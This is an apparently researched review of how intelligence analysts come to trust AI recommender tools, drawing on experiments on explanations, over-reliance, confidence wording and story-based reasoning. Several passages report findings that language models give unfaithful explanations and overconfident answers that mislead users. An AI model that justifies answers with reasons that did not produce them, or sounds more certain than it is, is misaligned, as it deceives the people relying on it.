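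The rules for uncertainty are the most exact. Analysts must choose their words from a seven-step scale that runs from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%). "Likely" means 55–80%, and "very likely" means 80–95%. Confidence is separate and concerns the evidence and reasoning behind the judgement. The shipping analyst might think it likely that the company controls the tanker but have low confidence, because her evidence is one customs form. She must not state both in the same sentence. A recommender's similarity score only measures how alike two documents or two readers are, so it would be a serious mistake to treat a score of 0.85 as a probability and report it as "very likely".

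People don't always follow such rules consistently either. The National Intelligence University found that agencies struggled with the 2007 version of the directive because it required confidence levels without defining them.

ODNI has started to extend its rules to AI. Its *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* leaves analytic bias to the existing standards, while a standard signed in December 2024 sets rules for how officers cite AI-generated reporting and AI services, according to Federal News Network. Researchers have adapted tradecraft standards into a scorecard for AI tools, and *PADTHAI-MM* (2024) incorporates that scorecard into a design method. In March 2026, ODNI was still working on a policy framework to speed up AI adoption, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026).

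A citation shows that an analyst used a program, but not whether it was reliable enough for the job. An article in Just Security argues that intelligence professionals must understand a tool's training data, biases, confidence levels and failure modes. That seems too much to expect of one analyst with a deadline, particularly if the vendor treats the algorithm as a trade secret. An agency could have specialists test the tool and give analysts the results for their own kind of work.

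### Feedback that arrives late or never

People often learn how far to trust something by seeing whether it turns out to be right. A driver soon finds out whether the satellite navigation was correct, but an analyst may wait years to learn whether a company was evading sanctions, or never find out. If she warns of an attack and the police step up patrols, she may not be able to tell whether the patrols deterred the attackers or there were no attackers.

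The few results an analyst gets can mislead her. Suppose one tool is right 90% of the time and another 60%, with each recommendation independent of the last. If she follows up three recommendations and all are good, she still can't safely rule out the worse tool, because it would produce that run 22% of the time (0.6³), compared with 73% for the better one (0.9³). Ten good results in a row would be much stronger evidence, since the better tool would produce them 35% of the time and the worse one only 0.6%, but she may never get ten clear answers about one kind of question.

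An analyst may not know for years whether a company broke the law. Knowing why the tool recommended an item can partly make up for this delay, because she can check a reason such as a shared address that same afternoon.

Stephen Dorton and his colleague Harper studied how trust develops in these conditions using the critical incident technique, in which an interviewer asks about one real event in detail. Twenty-nine people with experience in US military or intelligence organisations described 30 incidents in which they had gained or lost trust in an AI system at work. CIMSEC's *Trustable AI*, an early account of the study, lists false alarms and the fear of losing one's job to AI among the possible factors in gaining or losing trust. Explainability and performance came up most often, and most incidents involved at least two factors.

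Those two factors match the two needs fairly closely, and the study is the best evidence here that working professionals care about both. It can't show how often either one matters in everyday work, because participants chose incidents they remembered. A gain in trust also doesn't mean that the tool was trustworthy.

*Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Dorton, 2022) returns to the same incidents and quotes more from the participants. One said it took the team a month or longer to find the actual answer. By then, people had "latched on" to the AI's figure, and the team had to tell them that their bosses had been given the wrong number. Another participant described a model trained on labels from analysts of uneven quality, without ground truth (independently established correct answers). The analysts could not rate their confidence or answer "I don't know". An accuracy figure based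 on such labels would measure how well the model agreed with those analysts, not how often it was right.

### Deception

ODNI lists "possible denial and deception" among the factors that affect a source's quality. Denial means hiding information, as when a captain switches off a tanker's position signal, while deception means supplying false information, as when he broadcasts the position of a port he never visited.

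Suppose a tool recommends investigating any tanker whose location signal stops near a sanctioned port. A shipowner who works this out can leave the signal on and send false coordinates. The tool then recommends nothing, and the analyst is reassured. An analyst who sees only a risk score can't tell which of its inputs the shipowner controls, but one who knows the rule can work out how to evade it and look for satellite images that don't match the broadcast positions.

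Good test results are less helpful here than usual. A tool may have been right 95% of the time on last year's voyages, but an analyst can infer little from that figure about an owner who has since changed tactics. Interpretability also has a drawback, because a rule that is easy for the analyst to understand is also easy for the owner to evade if he learns it. An agency could reasonably show its analysts the reasons for a recommendation and keep those reasons secret from everyone else.

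Hepenstal and colleagues found that the analysts they interviewed already looked for contradictions, corroboration and counterarguments, and compared best-case and worst-case scenarios. To do the same with a recommendation, an analyst has to know what it is based on.

### What the analyst never sees

A recommender also affects the report by leaving documents out, which is serious because ODNI requires analysts to use all relevant information. For example, a tool might search an archive of 10,000 port records and show an analyst 50, of which 30 are relevant to her question. The tool has missed only 10 relevant records if the archive contains 40, but 270 if it contains 300. She can't tell from her screen how many it missed, because she sees the same 50 records either way.

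Explaining the 50 recommendations would not reveal the difference. She needs to know how much the tool tends to miss, which someone can estimate by testing it on an archive where the relevant records are known. She can also read a random sample of the records it left out. In a sample of 100 of the 9,950 hidden records, she would expect to find about 0.1 relevant ones in the first case and 2.7 in the second, so a sample of this size would usually reveal a bad failure but not a small one.

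After something went unreported, one of Dorton's participants could not tell whether the AI had missed it or someone had disregarded the AI's alert. These failures need different fixes, since retraining the model won't help if people are ignoring its alerts.

Doing without the tool would not solve this. The foreword to *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), a report from CETaS, the security centre of Britain's Alan Turing Institute, warns that without AI the government risks "drowning in data" and missing new threats. An analyst who searches by hand also leaves most of the archive unread, and her habits determine which part. A fair assessment of the tool would compare what she misses with and without it.

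### Colleagues, managers and screens

Researchers usually treat trust in AI as a matter between one user and one system. In the 30 incidents, Dorton found 27 cases in which other people's dealings with the AI had changed a participant's trust. Seventeen arose before the participant used the AI. In ten of those, trust depended on whether users or experts had helped to develop the system, and in the other seven on who had supplied or labelled its data. Seven more cases arose during use. In four of them, people who had worked without the AI reached the same conclusion, as when another intelligence cell confirmed a threat in the area. One participant trusted a system more because they could "yell across the hallway" to get it fixed. The remaining three cases arose after use, for instance when colleagues used outputs that were verifiably wrong.

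Most of this is information about whether the tool is reliable. An analyst who learns that inexperienced staff labelled the training data has a reason to doubt every result, but she learns nothing about why the tool produced a particular one. Dorton proposes a model in which trust depends on *m* factors between user and system plus *n* kinds of involvement by other people. The model is notional because he did not estimate how much each one affects trust. He also concedes that bad data from colleagues may just be a sign of poor performance, which existing models already cover.

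Other influences on trust have little to do with reliability. One user quoted in MITRE's *ELATE* (2024), a guide from a US research organisation, said that it was "not even the algorithm, but the user interface" that would raise their trust, and wanted something sleek, without "bazillions of buttons". Another, who had lost trust in a system, spent hours a day combing through reports in it and so used it less. Designers should fix a clumsy interface, but a sleek one can also raise trust in a poor tool, which makes calibration worse.

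More information doesn't always help analysts trust and interpret a recommendation, so designers also have to decide how much to give them. The Alan Turing Institute consulted people involved in national security for its 2022 study, *Human-Machine Teaming in Intelligence Analysis*. According to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence*, the study concluded that machine learning could help analysts sort and prioritise data, but that the people introducing it need to understand the setting analysts work in. The study also warned against explanations that are too mathematical and called for the right amount of information on performance.

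The Laboratory for Analytic Sciences, a US research group in Raleigh, North Carolina, ran a more specific project. *Communicating Trust in Recommended Articles to Analysts* (2025) examines how analysts perceive trust in recommendations and how a recommender's design can convey it. Analysts gave interviews and took part in a design exercise. The abstract reports no results, so the project can't yet be counted as evidence for either need.

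An analyst may also worry about what a tool reveals about her. *The impact of AI on intelligence analysis* (Vogel, Reid and colleagues, 2021) discusses accountability and management alongside algorithmic transparency, and draws on research into workplace surveillance. US intelligence agencies already monitor staff who hold security clearances, under rules that differ between agencies. A recommender that learns from an analyst's behaviour adds a log of her searches, clicks and reading times, which managers could use to judge her.

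If the analyst expects her boss to read the log, she may avoid an odd record that would be hard to justify, or keep a respectable document open longer than she needs to. The recommender would then learn from choices she made with her boss in mind. Neither an explanation of the port record nor an accuracy figure would address this worry. She would need to know who can read the log and what they may use it for.

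### Generative AI and the analyst's own skill

A language model can influence an analyst before there is any recommendation to explain. The June 2026 article on generative AI in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* argues that these models affect how analysts frame a problem and which approaches they consider. If a model turns "Is this company evading sanctions?" into "Which of its ships are evading sanctions?", the analyst may check every later answer carefully and never go back to the original question.

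The author, a researcher at the National Intelligence University, also warns that junior analysts, who learn judgement through long exchanges with senior ones, may have fewer of these exchanges if a program helps with their drafts. She expects models to push analysts towards mainstream interpretations, although the profession's standards call for alternatives and dissent.

The article is a short argument without new data, but the interview studies make parts of it plausible. Hepenstal's analysts developed expertise by working through tasks, defending their hypotheses and having peers review their work. Two of Dorton's participants lost trust in an AI system because colleagues had come to depend on it and could no longer spot its errors. Neither study measured how generative AI affects these skills. The article's claim that AI cannot think is less well supported, since part of the evidence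 is that a language model will output the same claim when asked. A model's description of itself is poor evidence for or against this, but the article's warnings don't depend on the claim.

Narrower thinking would also weaken one way analysts check a tool. Confirmation from another cell is valuable because its analysts reached the conclusion independently. If both cells started with hypotheses from the same model, they could agree because both had relied on the same mistake. The article recommends using several models together with human judgement. This helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes, and an agency would have to test whether they do.

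Others expect AI to make analysis better and more accountable. Skiadas (2025), in *AI as a Strategic Force Multiplier*, sees it as an attractive way to extend what analysts can do. SCSP's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), from a joint US-Australian project, favours adopting it with a trained workforce. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* makes the boldest case, predicting continuous assessments tailored to each reader and claiming that AI makes analytic accuracy measurable "for the first time in history".

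A program can record thousands of dated predictions in a consistent form, which few analysts have time to do. An agency could then learn which kinds of question the program answers well, which would be direct evidence of its reliability. But this possibility isn't new, because ODNI's standards already call for human analysts to make judgements clear enough to assess later. Someone also has to find out what happened, and a better record of predictions doesn't make it easier to uncover a secretive shipping company's dealings.

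The Cipher Brief also describes merging source handling and judgement into a single operation as an advantage. But merging them conflicts with ODNI's requirement that analysts distinguish the information they used from the judgements they drew from it. An analyst who received "The company controls this tanker" from such a system would have to separate the two again by finding the ownership record and checking whether it supported the claim.

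## Does explaining a recommendation help people rely on it correctly?

Analysts ask for reasons, but explanations may not improve their decisions. Suppose a tool gives an analyst 100 recommendations, 80 of them right, and she accepts 76 of the right ones and 14 of the wrong ones. She over-relies when she accepts a wrong recommendation and under-relies when she rejects a right one. The vendor then adds an explanation to every recommendation, and she works through another 100, of which 80 are again right.

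| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations accepted | 90 of 100 | 96 of 100 |
| Wrong ones accepted (over-reliance) | 14 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Right ones rejected (under-reliance) | 4 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Handled correctly | 82 of 100 | 82 of 100 |

A questionnaire would probably show that she trusts the tool more than before. But she handles no more recommendations correctly, because the explanations made her more willing to agree without helping her tell good recommendations from bad ones. If acting on a wrong record does three times as much harm as missing a right one, the total harm rises from 46 units (3 × 14 + 4) to 52 (3 × 17 + 1).

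Higher trust is therefore not evidence of better judgement. Even a score of 82 is only two points higher than an analyst would get by accepting every recommendation unread. To find out whether explanations help, researchers have to know the right answers in advance, include enough wrong recommendations, and record how people respond to each recommendation. Asking people for their own answers before showing them the advice also helps, because someone who agrees with a right recommendation may have reached the same conclusion alone.

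### Ten analysts and a mobile phone

Most evaluations of explanations use simple tasks and people without expertise. In *The Impact of System Transparency on Analytical Reasoning*, Hepenstal, Zhang and Wong (2023) gave a realistic investigation to ten working analysts from the UK's police, National Crime Agency, military and prison service. Someone had texted a known criminal, "I'll buy the gun," from an unidentified phone. The analysts had to identify the phone's owner by questioning Pan, a program that searches a network of people, phones, vehicles and organisations. Because of Covid restrictions, they watched Pan on a shared screen and told a researcher what to ask.

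All ten saw a diagram of the data behind each answer. Five of them could also read about the purpose and limits of each step in Pan's search. One important limit was that when an analyst asked how two parties were connected, Pan looked for the shortest chain of links between them and stopped after three links. An analyst who didn't know this could easily take "no connection found" to mean that no connection existed.

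One analyst in the group with descriptions made that mistake, but read the description and said, "but it is only looking for three. Oh right." The analyst then asked for other routes between the two companies. In the group without descriptions, all five misunderstood the system at some point. One dismissed a woman as a "red herring" after overlooking connections that the search had not returned.

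The researchers sorted 371 remarks by whether they showed understanding or misunderstanding, and counted the number of each kind per ten minutes. Analysts with the descriptions understood the system better (p = 0.042), misunderstood it less (p = 0.005), and left fewer gaps of more than three minutes between questions (p = 0.009). A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the descriptions had no effect. The groups did not differ detectably in how well they understood the case itself.

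Ten people is a very small sample. The researchers also ran five tests, each for a difference in one direction only. The usual correction for five tests requires a p-value below 0.01, so the finding on better understanding would no longer be statistically significant, but the other two findings still would be.

The exercise can't settle whether the descriptions reduced over-reliance, because all ten analysts reached a plausible hypothesis and the evidence in the scenario was too thin to prove any hypothesis right. But it does show that analysts can need two kinds of information, which designers often lump together as "explanation". Everyone could see the data that supported an answer, and this was enough for the simplest searches. For the complicated ones, analysts also needed to know where the program had stopped searching.

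### Counting cars with a fake AI

In *The Devil You Don't Know*, Hood (2023) measured accuracy directly. Hood, a researcher at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, ran the study during a fellowship at the National Intelligence University. He recruited 75 imagery analysts, of whom 47 finished, and asked them to count the four-door sedans in four blurry satellite images. An AI suggested a count for each image. Some analysts saw only that count. The others saw the output of six statistical models, with scores for how well each fitted the data, and had to find the count from the best-fitting model.

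The analysts who saw the detailed version had an average error of 3.94, compared with 6.06 for those who saw only a number (p = 0.03). Whether this counts as a success for explanation depends on how the explanation could have helped.

Hood didn't use an AI to generate the suggested counts. He drew them at random from a range centred on the true count, so they were right on average but uninformative about any particular image. The table of models therefore couldn't have shown the analysts which suggestions to accept. Hood measured reliance by how close the analysts' counts came to the suggestions, and found no significant difference between the groups (p = 0.26). The more accurate group must have gained its accuracy some other way, but the cause is unclear. A dense table may have made people look harder at the photograph, though Hood found no difference in engagement either.

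He describes experts' engagement with the more detailed version as grudging. This is hard to assess because the monograph contradicts itself. According to its summary of results, this version reduced people's dislike of the AI, but according to its discussion, dislike increased. The monograph is also inconsistent about which group thought it relied on the AI more, although the figures suggest it was the group that saw only a number.

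In a second experiment, Hood asked 124 current and former business analysts and editors to count the mistakes in passages of text. He let half of them choose between the bare number and the detailed version, and 68% of that half chose the bare number. People who had a choice did about as well as those assigned to the detailed version, whichever format they picked. Hood concludes that having a choice may matter more than explainability.

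That finding needs to be replicated. About 89% of the people who could choose a format finished the task, compared with 45% of those who couldn't, so the finishers in the two groups may have differed in patience or skill. The monograph also prints the same pair of averages, 3.30 and 3.90, for errors and for self-reported reliance, which suggests a copying mistake. Even if the effect is real, Hood's advice was random, so we can't tell from it whether choosing a format helps analysts catch a bad recommendation from a working tool.

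### Trust without an explanation

People can learn something about a tool's quality just by using it. Chaparro Osman, Rebensky and colleagues (2023), in *Wires Crossed in A Digital World*, asked six people to play intelligence analysts researching the security of internet-connected devices. Each used two versions of an article recommender, one that found relevant articles and one that returned mostly irrelevant ones. They reviewed 72 articles with each version and rated their trust in it after every 24.

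Average trust rose and fell with the quality of the recommendations, and it fell further than it rose. So people's trust can follow a tool's overall performance without any explanation. But this is not the same as relying on the tool correctly. In interviews about the good version, two people mentioned deciding on an article by its title, which is efficient but can mislead them when a poor article has a good title.

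The developers also built a "Why was this recommended?" feature, which showed users certain keywords that an article contained. The two people who tried it had different ideas of what it would do and how it would change their search. The developers concluded that they needed to explain more about how the system searched. They later added a request for feedback whenever the user's choice differed from the program's prediction, but they were still testing this when they published.

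### Showing the conditions of the task

Designers can give users the information they need to judge a recommendation themselves, rather than explain the program's reasoning. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2024), in *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness*, tested this in a two-phase study in which people and a recommender jointly made a high-stakes decision. The researchers varied how much relevant information people had, how they assessed the proposed solution, and how reliable the recommender was. People who had more of the information the recommender used performed better, over-relied on it less, and could identify when its advice was unsafe to follow.

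*Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) then compared this approach with ordinary explanations. The data came from 180 people recruited online, who played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars. On each of ten trials, a participant looked at six charts describing a probe's planned landing and first decided whether to go ahead. A "Mission Computer" then gave a recommendation, and the participant made a final decision. The computer was right 60% of the time and failed in particular weather conditions.

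One group got no further help. Another saw three screens of context beforehand, covering navigation signals, weather and the expected angle of entry. A third got a one-sentence explanation with the verdict, citing two or three of the charts, and the last group got both. When the computer was wrong, its explanation cited charts that were ambiguous or contradicted its verdict, so an attentive participant had a chance of noticing the error.

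People without help made the right final decision about 70% of the time. Every form of help raised this to about 80%, with no significant difference between them. But people who got only the explanation were slightly more likely than those who got context to change their answer to match the computer's, whether or not the computer was right. The group without help reported slightly higher trust in the computer than the others, though the difference was not statistically significant. This result gives no reason to treat trust as a sign of good decisions.

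The evidence on deference is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper reports a p-value far below 0.0001, but the accompanying statistic corresponds to about 0.02, and that test compares all four groups at once. The data for the unaided and context groups also came from earlier experiments, so some of the difference could be due to who took part. Over-reliance remained substantial, since even people with help agreed with roughly 40% of the computer's wrong verdicts.

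For the shipping analyst, context might mean a panel showing which ports have sent no records this month and which ship names the tool transliterated. If she knows the tool does badly in those conditions, she can decide where to check. Context would help her less with errors that follow no visible pattern. The Mars computer failed whenever the weather was bad, but few tools for analysts will fail so predictably.

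### One item or the whole system

Researchers call an explanation of a single output "local" and an explanation of how the system works in general "global". For example, "This tanker shares the company's address" is a local explanation, while "The tool gives most weight to shared addresses and ignores ownership" is a global one. The descriptions of search limits in Pan were also more or less global.

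A local explanation is easier to keep accurate because it describes only one case. *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems* (Radensky, Downey and colleagues, 2021) reviews earlier work in which novices preferred local explanations and experts preferred global ones. In another study it cites, on software that predicts reoffending, local explanations helped people spot unfair treatment in individual cases, but people found global ones more useful for understanding the model.

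Radensky and her team ran two studies, each with 30 computer scientists using a recommender of research papers. Local explanations listed two to four terms that had raised a paper's ranking, while global explanations listed the 80 terms that mattered most across the feed. In the first study, people with both kinds felt more confident about explaining how the system should change, but none of the results was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

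The second study included a problem much like the missing port records. The researchers had set up a feed on misinformation in social media, but the recommender favored papers about the coronavirus and ranked papers about other misinformation near the bottom. The local explanation of a recommended paper would show sensible terms and give readers no cause for concern, but someone reading the global list might notice "covid" near the top and guess what was missing.

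People with only the global list identified a missed paper faster than people with both explanations (p = 0.018, uncorrected). However, they were no more accurate, the advantage did not appear with the other feed, and a follow-up did not confirm it. Seeing both explanations also slowed people down when picking out irrelevant papers. Participants could mostly judge a paper by its title, so explanations had little to add. An analyst deciding whether a tanker belongs to a company has no title to judge by, so the results might be different for her.

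An analyst may need local explanations to decide about one tanker and global ones to judge what her search missed, but no study described here has tested this on analysts.

### Earlier experiments, and committing first

Researchers had reason to doubt the value of explanations well before language models came into wide use. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that when a person and an AI were about equally good at a task, explanations improved their joint performance no more than displaying the AI's confidence did. Another team found that explanations were also no better than confidence displays at helping people match their trust to the AI's accuracy. Radensky and colleagues, who recount both studies, also describe an experiment in which explanations helped people judge an AI's answers to factual questions more than confidence scores did. The researchers who ran it suggested that the explanations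 helped because they gave people new evidence. In other tasks, explanations often show only how much weight the program gave to evidence already on the screen.

Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tried changing the user's behaviour instead. In 2021 they reported that "cognitive forcing functions" can reduce over-reliance by making people think before they accept advice, for instance by requiring them to enter their own answer first. The Mars experiment had all four groups enter their own answer first, so it can't show how much that step contributed.

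An analyst who commits to her own judgement before seeing the recommendation has something to compare it with. But this takes work, and a tool that saves her from reading 10,000 records is of little use if she has to judge them all beforehand. She could reasonably do it for a few important judgements, such as whether the company controls the tanker, and skip it for the order of a reading list. Users may resist even that. In Buçinca's experiment, people preferred the designs that made their reliance on the AI less appropriate.

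Research has not yet settled whether explanations help people rely on recommendations correctly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) contrasts work by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in which explanations seemed to help people use AI more efficiently, with Bansal's finding that some kinds of explanation can increase over-reliance.

### Fluent reasons from language models

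A language model can write a paragraph of reasons for any answer, including a wrong one, whereas older recommenders could offer little more than a list of keywords. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that language models also supply citations and neat structure, which can lead users to mistake a polished answer for a reliable one.

The reasons may also be unfaithful, meaning they do not reflect what produced the answer. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites work that measured how strongly models' written explanations supported their outputs and found that a large share did not match them. An analyst could notice some of these mismatches by reading carefully. Unfaithful reasons are harder to detect when they support the answer but played no part in producing it, such as a shared address that a separate component cites after the ranking is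 done. Even if the addresses match, the analyst has been misled about how the tool reached its answer and will look for its next mistake in the wrong place.

*Critical or Compliant?* varied whether the reasoning was correct and how confident it sounded, to separate the effect of good reasoning from that of good delivery. This is a better test than asking people whether they liked an explanation. If people trust flawed reasoning that sounds confident as much as they trust sound reasoning, the explanation is persuading them without helping them judge the recommendation. The paper also notes that explanations often make an AI seem more reliable even when the explanations are incorrect.

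Confident wording affects how much people rely on a model, even without an explanation. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) defines "overreliance risk" as the rate at which a model gives overconfident answers multiplied by the rate at which people rely on confident ones. If a model is overconfident in 20% of its answers and people rely on half of those, the risk is 10%. The researchers put the risk at nearly 10% for GPT-4o, on average across languages, and at 40% for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. Both models are now old, so these percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The formula still shows that a more accurate model is not necessarily safer. If its overconfident answers fall by half while people's reliance on them doubles, the risk stays the same.

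*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises two experiments on how people respond to false statements from a language model. In its account of the first, published as *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), 77 people solved a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip. The researchers had planted plausible falsehoods in the model's answers. People who over-relied heavily tended to skip reading the task, copy whole paragraphs and keep going back to the model. Some accepted a falsehood even after hesitating over it. Those who over-relied little read the task carefully and moved through the material in finer detail.

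An explanation can't help someone who pastes the paragraph without reading it. There is more hope for the people who hesitated, who already had doubts and might have caught the falsehood if they'd had a quick way to check it.

In the other experiment, researchers warned people about AI as a source of information. The warning lowered their general trust in AI but did not reduce the influence of its false claims on their reasoning. A training course that teaches analysts to be sceptical of AI could therefore lower the trust they report on questionnaires without changing how much they rely on AI in their reports.

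### Persuasion, time and checking

Explanations persuade partly because most of them present only one side. A sentence on why the tanker may belong to the company gives the analyst a reason to say yes, but it rarely includes the fact that 300 other companies share the address. Small changes in presentation can also shift people's decisions. In a separate experiment, Hood had 157 online workers play film executives. He first led some of them to feel like experts and others like novices, then gave them AI advice either in words ("likely") or as percentages. The "novices" accepted more recommendations if the format had changed since their practice round, although the change gave them no new reason to believe the advice.

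Explanations don't consistently slow people down. Participants in the Mars experiment took longer when they had more information, though most of the extra time came from having to mark each chart as good, bad or uncertain. But Hepenstal's analysts worked faster with the descriptions because they spent less time working out what Pan had done. Reading an explanation takes time, so it saves an analyst time overall only if it prevents a longer delay.

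Whether an explanation helps depends mostly on whether it makes the recommendation easier to check. Suppose 20% of recommendations are wrong and following up a wrong one wastes an hour. An analyst who accepts recommendations unchecked then loses an average of 12 minutes on each. If a check takes 20 minutes, she saves time by not checking, so over-relying on the tool is sensible when she is busy. If the tool links straight to the registry entry and the check takes five minutes, she is better off checking every time. A paragraph about why the tool is confident doesn't shorten the 20-minute check, and it makes her less likely to do it.

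Experiments may disagree largely because some explanations tell people more than others. Explanations helped people judge answers to factual questions when they supplied new evidence, and they helped Hepenstal's analysts when they disclosed a limit that nobody could have guessed from the diagram. They helped less when they restated what people could already see. If new information is what makes the difference, a tool that shows "shares an address with the company" beside a port record should also show the registry entry, the date it was last updated and the number of other companies at the address. The number of companies may well lead an analyst to reject the recommendation, so a vendor who measures success by acceptance has no incentive to display it.

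## What is a story representation, and how does it shape judgement?

Even if the analyst keeps the port record because of the registry entry, she still has to work out how the tanker is connected to evading sanctions. For that she needs an account of what the company did and why, which will also affect how she reads the next record.

### Four ways to write down the tanker case

A story representation is a structured account that links events and actors by time, cause and purpose, in a form that both people and programs can use. The usual list of its parts comes from research on jurors. In *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, the psychologists Hastie and Pennington describe an episode as an initiating event that gives someone a goal, the actions that follow, their consequences, and the circumstances around them. Each part can itself be an episode, so a story can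 be a hierarchy, with "the company hid its tanker" at the top and the registration of a new firm one level down. Because people know which parts to expect, they can notice a gap, such as an action without a motive.

Suppose the analyst has found out a little more about the tanker. She could write down the case in any of these forms.

| Form | The tanker case in that form |
|---|---|
| Timeline | 4 January: sanctions on an oil terminal take effect. 20 January: a new firm registers the tanker. 9 February: the tanker's position signal stops near the terminal. 12 February: the signal resumes. 27 February: the tanker unloads at the port. |
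| Link chart | Lines join the company to an address, the address to the new firm, the firm to the tanker, and the tanker to the port. More lines join the address to 300 other companies. |
| Argument | The new firm has the company's address, and firms at one address often have the same owner, so the company probably controls the tanker. Against this, the address belongs to an agent who registers firms for strangers. |
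| Story | Sanctions cut the company off from cheap oil. To go on buying it unnoticed, the company set up a new firm to own a tanker. The crew switched off the signal, loaded at the terminal and delivered the oil to the port. |

The timeline lets her check whether three days were long enough to load a tanker, a question the story's smooth wording hides. She can also include events on it before anyone knows whether they matter. The link chart is the only form that shows the 300 other companies at a glance, but it doesn't show whether the tanker unloaded before or after the sanctions began.

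The argument shows her the reasons for and against believing that the company controls the tanker. But an argument deals with one conclusion at a time. Bex, van Koppen and colleagues, in *A Hybrid Formal Theory of Arguments, Stories and Criminal Evidence*, point out that a chart of arguments cuts the events into pieces and leaves out background that would help a reader understand them.

The story supplies a purpose that explains why the new firm, the silent signal and the delivery might belong together. It also includes the tanker loading at the terminal, which nobody saw and which appears in none of her records. She inferred that event because the rest of the story depends on it.

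### Events and analysis

The story in the table is about the events under study, but an analyst can also tell the story of her own analysis. She started with the company's list of ships, the tool recommended a port record, she looked up the tanker's owner, and she considered whether the registration agent could explain the address. The actors in this story are the analyst, her colleagues and the tool, and the purposes are hers. The order also changes, because she learned about the February unloading before the January registration.

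A reader can accept one of these stories and reject the other, since the analyst may describe her searches accurately and still be wrong about the company. Her account of the analysis is also much easier to check, because software can log searches, while nobody logged what the shipowner intended. Later work on records of analysis builds on this ability to log searches.

Analysts rarely call either one a story. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Understanding Narratives for National Security* (2018), Josh Kerbel of the National Intelligence University said that they speak of "analytic lines", the stories they tell themselves and each other to make sense of a subject. They tend to reserve the word "narrative" for the stories that groups like al-Qaeda tell. According to Kerbel, analysts usually judge whether new information is useful by comparing it with the prevailing line.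 If he is right, the story affects which evidence they keep as well as how they arrange it.

Analysts can build a story deliberately, using a method that a text from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence calls "situational logic". The analyst develops a coherent, plausible narrative, working backwards to causes or forwards to outcomes. The method suits almost any situation, however unusual, and can accommodate a lot of detail.

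### The same evidence in a different order

According to Pennington and Hastie's story model, a juror builds a story from the testimony and her knowledge of similar events, learns the possible verdicts from the judge, and picks the verdict that best fits her story. She bases her decision on the story rather than directly on the evidence. The shipping analyst does something similar when she compares her account of the company with the legal definition of sanctions evasion.

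In *Evidence Evaluation in Complex Decision Making*, Pennington and Hastie (1986) asked people from jury pools for individual verdicts. Those who chose different verdicts had built different stories from the same trial, although they understood the verdict options in much the same way. In a later memory study, people tended to say they recognised sentences that fitted the story behind their verdict, including some that had never appeared in the evidence. But neither study showed that stories cause verdicts, because a juror could decide first and then build a story to justify the decision.

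To test this, Pennington and Hastie (1987), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, varied how easily people could build each side's story. They played 130 college students a taped summary of a real murder trial in which the defendant claimed self-defence, and asked them to choose between murder and not guilty. The summary had 100 sentences, 50 for each side. Everyone heard the same sentences, but each side's evidence came either in story order, following the original events, or in the jumbled order in which witnesses had given it at the trial. The prosecution always went first. The table shows how many students chose "guilty".

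| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

The share of guilty verdicts differed by 47 percentage points between the two extremes, although the evidence was the same. If the groups were equal in size, each had only about 32 students, so any one percentage could be off by about 15 points, but a gap of 47 is too large to be due to chance. Students also rated a side's case as stronger when they had heard it in story order.

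The students who heard both sides in story order were more confident than the others, whichever verdict they chose, and this result is harder to explain. According to Hastie and Pennington, jurors are more confident in a story if it covers the evidence, is complete, consistent and plausible, and has no good rival, so hearing two well-told rival stories should make them less certain. Pennington and Hastie had not predicted the result, though they took it as a sign that the strength of the alternative story matters. A simpler explanation is that people feel surer of any conclusion when the evidence is easy to follow. That would be a problem for analysts, because a clearly presented story can still be false.

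The experiment used a single case, and the participants did not deliberate. It also could not show that story order made the verdicts worse, because it had no independent way to establish the right verdict. Professionals may also behave differently. When Hastie and Pennington observed four trial judges responding to their test cases, the judges built stories too, but spent much more time than jurors on witnesses' credibility and on the steps from evidence to conclusion. Trained analysts may be more like those judges, but four judges are too few to tell.

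Jurors also compare a case with their idea of a typical crime. Many imagine kidnapping as a stolen child and a ransom note, and they convict less often when the facts amount to kidnapping but don't match that image. Similarly, an analyst who pictures sanctions evasion as a tanker that has turned off its tracking signal could overlook a company that evades sanctions with forged invoices.

### Two teams and a soldering iron

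*The role of narrative in collaborative reasoning and intelligence analysis*, a 2020 case study in *PLOS ONE*, is closer to analysts' work. Two teams had two days to write an intelligence report on a fictional bombing, using an online platform called SWARM. They had to assess the likelihood that each of four suspects was involved in terrorism. The researchers studied the teams' chat transcripts and final reports.

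In the exercise, police had found a bomb-making workshop in the basement of a phone shop, and a soldering iron there carried DNA from an old friend of the shop's owner. The background reading mentioned, among many other details, that one person can carry another's DNA to an object, and that the two men had shared a hookah pipe the night before the raid. One team member suggested that the pipe explained the DNA. Within the same minute, another pointed out that this could be true only if the owner had gone down to the workshop after sharing the pipe.

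The researchers call such fragments "micro-narratives". The teams checked them against the evidence, common sense and each other. For example, when someone asked how an old computer had got into the basement, several possibilities came up in the chat. Whoever moved it could have been a terrorist or have known about the plot without joining it. The basement's tenants might have salvaged it from the rubbish, or the owner might have invented the tenants. Both teams then used the explanation about the pipe in their reports. One team concluded that the friend could have handled the iron himself, but that the owner had more probably transferred the friend's DNA to it.

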